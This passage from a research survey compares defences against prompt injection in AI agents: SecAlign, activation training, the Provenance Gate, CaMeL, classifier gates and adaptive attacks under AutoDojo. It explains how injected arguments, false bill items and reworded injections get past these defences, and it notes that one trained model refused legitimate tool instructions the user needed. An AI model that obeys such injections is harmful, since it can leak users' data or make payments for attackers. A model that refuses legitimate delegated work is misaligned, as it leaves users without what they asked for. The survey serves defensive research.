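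Steering only while the model reads might therefore come too early. But the search still succeeded on 11 of 18 samples when steering was also applied at every step of the reply. The model may already have made its decision by the time the probes can detect it. Other probes might find an earlier sign.

### Training a model to ignore injected text

Developers can also change the model's weights so that it ignores instructions in the data without an edit at run time. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues did this in SecAlign. For each prompt $x$ that contains an injection, the training data has a reply $y^+$ that carries out the user's task and a reply $y^-$ that obeys the injection. Training uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

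$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training reacts to the difference. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the bracket rises from 0 to $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and the loss falls. The model learns to prefer the user's task, but the formula doesn't require it to label the injection as an attack.

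Russinovich trained gpt-oss-20b this way on 8,640 pairs. None of the static attacks in two held-out tests succeeded. The search for a wording that changed an argument was scored as succeeding on 1 of 18 samples, but that was an error, because the model had quoted the injection without adopting it. However, the search used styles of wording also found in SecAlign's training data, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always beat Meta-SecAlign, which was trained on the same principle. The result may therefore not extend to unfamiliar attacks.

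The trained model completed about 90% as many ordinary tasks as the original. It failed two tasks because the training had also made it refuse legitimate instructions in a tool's output that the user needed it to follow.

Training on replies becomes expensive for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Activation consistency training, or ACT, avoids this by working on the activations just before the reply begins. As *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* describes, it compares two versions of a prompt, one clean and one with an injection, and minimises

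$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\|h_{\ell,t}(\text{injected}) - h^{0}_{\ell,t}(\text{clean})\right\|^2$$

where $h$ comes from the model being trained, $h^0$ comes from a frozen copy of the original, $\ell$ runs over the layers, and $t$ runs over the last few tokens, which are the same in both prompts. There are usually about six of these, and they mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. If the activation at one of them is (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (5, 2) on the injected one, it adds $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ to the loss. Training pushes this towards zero, so the model should begin its reply as if the injection weren't there.

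The researchers trained each of five reasoning models on 500 injections and 500 ordinary prompts. They compared ACT with training the model to reproduce its clean reply. On gpt-oss-20b, static attacks from one benchmark succeeded 29.6% of the time with ACT and 4.4% with training on replies. When another model learned to attack each defended version, the order reversed, and attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time with ACT and 57.4% with training on replies.

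ACT was also the more robust of the two under adaptive attack on three of the other four models, but neither method withstood the attack on Gemma-4-E4B. The only goal in the adaptive test was to make the model print a particular word. None of the tests involved tools, so they don't show how well ACT would protect an agent. ACT also controls only the activations at the start of the reply. The model can still attend to the injected text as it writes, so attacks on arguments might succeed, as they did against CounterSteer.

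### Deciding without the outsider's text

A system can avoid needing a robust model by keeping outside text away from the decision. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) describes one such defence, the Provenance Gate. It doesn't classify comments as attacks or non-attacks, so it isn't a recognition gate despite its name.

One defence that makes no recognition decision protects models that answer only with a probability, an option or a score. Jev, one such model, might decide whether a support ticket is urgent. Instructions hidden in the text rarely change its answer, but arguments can. In one example, Jev correctly rates a sarcastic film review as negative, then raises the rating to neutral when two outside comments interpret a phrase in the review as praise. The comments contain no instruction and no new fact. Wang and colleagues used comments of this kind to overturn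 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and 47–67% of those made by five other models.

The gate divides the input into the original record $s_0$, entries from authorised sources $A$, and entries from everyone else $U$. It asks the model $M$ to answer the question $q$ without $U$, and returns

$$d_T = d\big(M(s_0 \oplus A,\ q)\big)$$

where $\oplus$ means appending the entries and $d$ reads the decision from the answer. If the decision with $U$ included is different, the gate reports the attempt. If authorised entries change the original decision, it also asks the model whether they changed the facts or the rule for deciding, and refers a changed rule to a person. It refers borderline answers too.

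Suppose a ticket is not urgent when it arrives. A manager then adds that the fault affects a hospital, which makes it urgent, but an outsider's comment leads the model to classify it as not urgent. The decision is the same before and after the two entries, so a system that checked only for a change would do nothing. The Provenance Gate still runs the model again without the comment and returns "urgent".

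None of the inputs to the returned decision contains $U$, so nothing an attacker writes in $U$ can affect the decision, however well they know the gate. This guarantee holds only if the application labels every source correctly and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Jev meets the second condition only approximately, since 1.4% of its decisions changed when the researchers repeated a question with no added text.

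Wang and colleagues replayed 75 successful attacks on Jev, and the gate blocked all of them, but this adds little to the proof. Those cases had no authorised entries, so the gate kept the original decision in all but one borderline case, which it referred to a person. A more useful test is whether the gate lets legitimate changes through. In a small set of test cases, it accepted every legitimate change on Jev but held back 45.5% on kev-0.8B, a small model that often misclassified new facts as new rules.

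The returned decision is the same as if the model had never seen the outside comments. That suits a ticket system in which outsiders may comment but shouldn't decide. However, a customer who points out a real mistake can't affect the decision until an authorised person repeats the point. An assistant that must summarise Daniel's email can't use this method, because without the email it has nothing to summarise.

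### Planning before reading

An agent can use outside text more safely if it decides what to do before reading it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, ordinary software stores it under a name such as "address 1", and the privileged model uses the name without seeing the address.

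CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea further. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the privileged model writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their manager. The program reads the calendar, asks the quarantined model to format the entries, and emails the result to the manager's address. An attacker who has written a calendar entry can't add another call or change the address. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the entry can still alter the email's content, so the manager might receive a false schedule.

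If the user asks the assistant to send the schedule to an address in Daniel's email, the attacker may be able to change the recipient. The interpreter labels that address as untrusted, and a policy can refuse to send private data to it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical model of such systems in which the label stays with the value wherever the program uses it. It also proves that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value the system treats as trusted. The policy still makes a decision, but it's based on the labels, not the wording, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker.

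The guarantee depends on the labels covering every way information can travel. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a program where they don't. The program asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about private notes and sends one of two fixed messages depending on the answer. Neither message contains anything from the notes, so neither carries their label. But an attacker who controls how the model answers and sees which message is sent can learn something about the notes. To prevent this, the system would also need to label the choice between the messages.

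*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL leaves the model unchanged, so a company that rents its model can use CaMeL. The paper also warns that features of Python make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and it recommends a special-purpose language. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to multi-agent systems.

All of these designs give up some flexibility. The privileged model has to plan without knowing what the documents say, which is difficult when the next step depends on their contents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

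### When the user delegates authority

When a user tells an assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, obeying the file is part of the task, even if an attacker has added a line to it. Russinovich calls this delegated authority, and it accounts for 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases he used. With CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded in 14 of those 36 cases and in none of the other 141 that he could score. He separated the two groups after looking at the failures, but he used only the wording of the user's request to do so and applied the same split to the undefended model.

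CounterSteer does badly against attacks that rely on delegated authority because the activations it suppresses are weaker or absent when the user has authorised the text. In a separate run, SecAlign showed the same weakness, as all nine attacks that succeeded against it relied on delegated authority. Training the model to resist these attacks would risk making it refuse more legitimate instructions.

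Tracking provenance doesn't solve the problem when a user asks for the steps in a file to be followed and an attacker has added a line to that file. If the file is labelled as authorised, the Provenance Gate accepts the attacker's line along with the rest. If it is labelled as unauthorised, the gate ignores the whole file and the user doesn't get what they asked for. CaMeL's privileged model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the file that lists them. A developer could let the quarantined model choose the steps, but the attacker could then influence that choice within the limits set by the policies.

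The false bill from earlier is a milder case, because the user delegates only the amount. CaMeL can record that the $480 came from the bill, but a policy that lets the assistant pay bills has to accept amounts from bills. Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with ROPE, which allows a value into a sensitive argument only if it comes from the user or a source the user named. The user named the bill, so the false amount would pass. In AutoDojo's tests, CounterSteer did worst on banking tasks, where 45.8% of attacks succeeded. The text that worked was a false item on a bill.

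The system could ask the user to confirm the payment, which would work if the user remembered owing $48. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people who are tired or overloaded with such requests may approve unsafe ones.

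## Whether a gate that can be beaten is still worth having

Every defence described so far lets some attacks through, and a recognition gate is among the easiest to add. Willison argues, however, that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security. Attackers will look for the 1% that still work, and one success is enough to steal someone's private data.

The opposing argument is that many attackers won't try very hard to get past a gate. If someone copies a well-known injection onto a web page, even a simple gate may stop it with few resources. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful but limited, although their adaptive attacks mostly got past the ones they tested.

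Both sides can be right because they have different attackers in mind. A gate's value to an operator depends on who attacks the system, how often they attack, and how much ordinary work the gate disrupts.

### Several defences on one test

Russinovich compared gates with other defences on one model, gpt-oss-20b, using the same 180 AgentDojo cases for each. One of the methods he compared, CounterSteer, is his own. It subtracts a fixed vector from everything a tool returns.

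Another contender, AGRI, is a gate that uses a probe on the model's activations to estimate whether the model has been exposed to an injection. If the probe's score passes 0.5, the system writes the opening of the model's reasoning to steer it away from the attack. AGRI's developers released only the probes, so Russinovich trained his own and built the rest from their description.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to undefended | User's task completed under attack |
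|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | – | 55.1% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% | 61.6% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 31.1% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | – |
| Protect AI's detector | 3.4% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 10.6% |

PIGuard stopped almost every attack, but it also deleted 56% of the harmless messages that tools returned, which is too many for an agent to work properly. PromptGuard-2 deleted no harmless messages but let through about a fifth of the attacks. CounterSteer and AGRI fall between these two gates.

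With PromptGuard-2, the agent completed the user's task in 31.1% of attacked cases, compared with 55.1% without any defence. When the gate flagged a message, the system deleted all of it, including information the user needed. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working could exploit this by adding an obvious injection to a useful document. Deleting only the suspicious sentence would preserve more information, but Russinovich did not test that here.

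Small differences in the table mean little. Each defence had its own undefended run for comparison, and the attacks succeeded in only 41.5% of cases in AGRI's. AGRI therefore reduced successful attacks by about 85% and CounterSteer by about 81%. The ordinary tasks number only about 55, so one task changes the score by nearly two points. Without the conversion of unusual characters before scoring, CounterSteer's 90.6% falls to 84.6%. (The CounterSteer figures in the previous section come from another run of the same test.)

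The results also vary by model. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI let through 10.0% of attacks without losing any ordinary tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, PIGuard let through 0.6% and kept 92.3% of ordinary tasks, but Llama could complete only about a quarter of the tasks to begin with, so false alarms had few successful tasks to disrupt.

### How the order changes under AutoDojo

The attacks in that comparison were static. AutoDojo, which Ma, Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses an adaptive attacker that tries an injection on the defended agent, rewrites the injection based on the result, and tries again.

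Russinovich started the attacker with four fixed texts and allowed six rounds of rewriting. He averaged the success rates over 36 combinations of workplace, attacker's goal and injection position. The table compares the results with those for the static attacks.

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b, static | gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo | Qwen3-30B, static | Qwen3-30B, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 67.3% | 48.9% | 73.0% |
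| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 52.7% | 22.8% | 67.0% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 16.6% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 41.1% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 17.5% | 7.2% | 18.8% |

On gpt-oss-20b, PIGuard lost its clear lead and was level with AGRI and CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer went from second place to a clear first. PromptGuard-2 was the only one of these defences that had caused no ordinary tasks to fail on either model, but on Qwen3-30B it was now only slightly better than no defence.

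As with CounterSteer, most of the successful attacks on PromptGuard-2 needed no rewriting. On gpt-oss-20b, the best of the four starting texts succeeded 49.9% of the time, and six rounds of rewriting added less than three percentage points. An attacker who only tried four prepared texts would have done almost as well, which weakens the claim that PromptGuard-2 stops unskilled attackers.

Six rounds is also far fewer than the hundreds of queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed, so the AutoDojo figures are better read as minimum success rates for a determined attacker.

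Recognising an attack does not always stop it. In many of the successful attacks on AGRI, the probe fired and the system added its text to the model's reasoning, but the model carried out the attack anyway. A gate that blocked the message would have stopped those attacks, but would also have blocked every harmless message that set off the probe. AGRI's added text also led the model to reread its sources, which made the text it had to process about ten times as long.

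Every defence on gpt-oss-20b did worst on the banking tasks, where the attack using a false item on a bill succeeded. PIGuard and CounterSteer each let through 45.8% of attacks on those tasks.

### Why SecAlign held up when Meta SecAlign did not

In Russinovich's tests, AutoDojo succeeded 16.0% of the time against SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which uses the same kind of training.

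The models and the attackers were both different. Russinovich trained his own version of gpt-oss-20b, which reasons at length before it acts, while Meta SecAlign is a published model based on Llama. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best against each defence, whereas Russinovich ran AutoDojo the same way against every defence he tested. AutoDojo had six rounds, while Nasr and colleagues' searches on AgentDojo could use hundreds of queries.

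The attacker's strength probably affects the results more than the choice of model does. When Yang and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign with AutoDojo's attacks for their work on CODEL, 18.9% succeeded, close to the 16.0% for SecAlign. The two tests used different setups, so they don't show which model is more secure. But they suggest that Meta SecAlign also looks fairly robust against a weak adaptive attacker, and that SecAlign might fail against a strong one. Russinovich did not test SecAlign with an attack as large as Nasr and colleagues'.

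SecAlign's average also combines very different results across tasks. No attack succeeded in two of the four simulated workplaces, but 47% succeeded in banking. Even when a model has been trained to resist injections, we therefore still need to know how hard the attacker tried. The same applies to models trained with PIPETTE, which persistent attackers could sometimes beat.

### What happens when attacks are rare

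Test sets such as AgentDojo contain many attacks, but most documents an agent reads contain none. Suppose an agent reads 1,000,000 documents, 100 of which contain an attack. Its gate detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary documents.

The gate then raises 99 true alarms and misses one attack. It also raises 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms, which makes 10,098 alarms in total. Only about one in 102 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

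$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ is the false positive rate and $b$ is the share of documents that contain an attack. When $b$ is very small, improving $d$ hardly changes the result. A perfect detection rate would add one true alarm in this example. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false ones, and roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real.

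How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends one minute checking each of the 10,098 alarms, the work takes about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong 101 times out of 102 may also stop looking carefully. If the system skips flagged documents instead, the agent loses 1% of its material. That may be acceptable for an assistant that compares hundreds of web pages, but not for one that handles invoices.

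A second check can reduce false alarms. If another gate with the same error rates examined only the flagged documents, and its mistakes were independent of the first gate's, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The system would miss two attacks instead of one. The improvement would be smaller if the gates made some of the same mistakes. As with JBShield's two signals, an attacker would need to fool only one gate.

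### How common injections are on the web

The example's rate of 100 attacks per million documents is an assumption. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured the rate for public web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to separate instructions meant for AI systems from articles that only discussed them.

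They confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or roughly 8 per million, which is about a twelfth of the rate in the example. At that rate, the same gate would raise about 10,000 alarms per million pages, and only one in 1,250 would be real.

Many of the confirmed injections did not try to harm the agent's user. Some forbade AI systems to reuse the page's content, and others tried to expose automated visitors by asking them to include a certain word in their reply. The most common kind tried to make the model produce nonsense. Only 10 pages tried to steal data, including those from two further sources that the researchers also searched. An operator therefore also has to decide which injections the gate should stop. Skipping a page because its owner forbids AI training, for example, may not protect the user.

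Most of these injections would also be easy to avoid without a gate. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and technical headers, so a rule that always removes those parts would remove the injections regardless of their wording. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the injections succeeded at most 8% of the time when the models received plain text, and 0.2–1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

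Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, which seems to favour simple gates. But they searched for known phrases, so their data would miss attacks with unfamiliar wording. Their results cannot show what share of all injections a phrase filter would catch.

A phrase filter can have very few false alarms. The search matched 20,350 pages, and nearly half contained a confirmed injection. The other 10,674 were false alarms, about one for every 112,000 pages searched. The filter can therefore stop careless attackers with almost no disruption to ordinary work, but anyone who rewords the injection may get past it.

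Google searched several editions of the same archive and published its results in April 2026. Its researchers also found that most matches for typical phrases were harmless, often in teaching material or research papers. They sorted the matches with a language model and then checked the results by hand. Most of the attacks they found were simple, and many looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase cannot be converted into a rate.

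Some attackers are after money. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes injections found by the security company Forcepoint that gave agents complete instructions for a PayPal payment. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

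These web figures don't give the rate for email, and the average web page is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who targets a particular company's assistant. That attacker can send the assistant a hundred messages in a day, and can test them first if the company's gate is available to download.

### What a gate adds, and what an operator may do next

A gate is also worth less when the model behind it already resists most attacks. Suppose a model follows 48% of injections, and a gate stops 60% of the ones that would have succeeded. The gate prevents about 29 successful attacks in every 100 attempts. If a better model follows only 4%, the same gate prevents about two, but it still raises just as many false alarms on ordinary documents. The gate might do even worse, because the injections that still work on a robust model may be the hardest to recognise.

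Developers' published tests often don't show how much a gate adds to a recent model. For example, the GPT-Red tests of GPT-5.6 and Kurakin and colleagues' tests of Gemini cover the models alone.

The complaint about false confidence concerns what operators do after they install a gate. The expected loss from attacks is

$$L = n\,p\,D$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the share that succeed and $D$ is the average damage from a success. In Russinovich's static test on gpt-oss-20b, PromptGuard-2 reduced $p$ from 48.3% to 20.5%. If the operator changes nothing else, the expected loss falls by more than half. But if the gate persuades the operator to connect the agent to accounts where a successful attack does 2.4 times as much damage, the benefit disappears. Against AutoDojo, where $p$ fell only from 67.3% to 52.7%, a 28% increase in damage would be enough.

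The damage from an attack that gets past the gate depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint's researchers consider a browser assistant that can only summarise pages a low risk, and one that can send emails or make payments a high-impact target. For the summariser, a gate that takes little compute and raises few false alarms is probably worth having even if a skilled attacker can beat it. The operator of an agent that makes payments should assume that some attacks will get past the gate, and set the agent's permissions and spending limits accordingly.

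An operator also has to keep testing the gate against new attacks. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem a company can solve and then leave behind.
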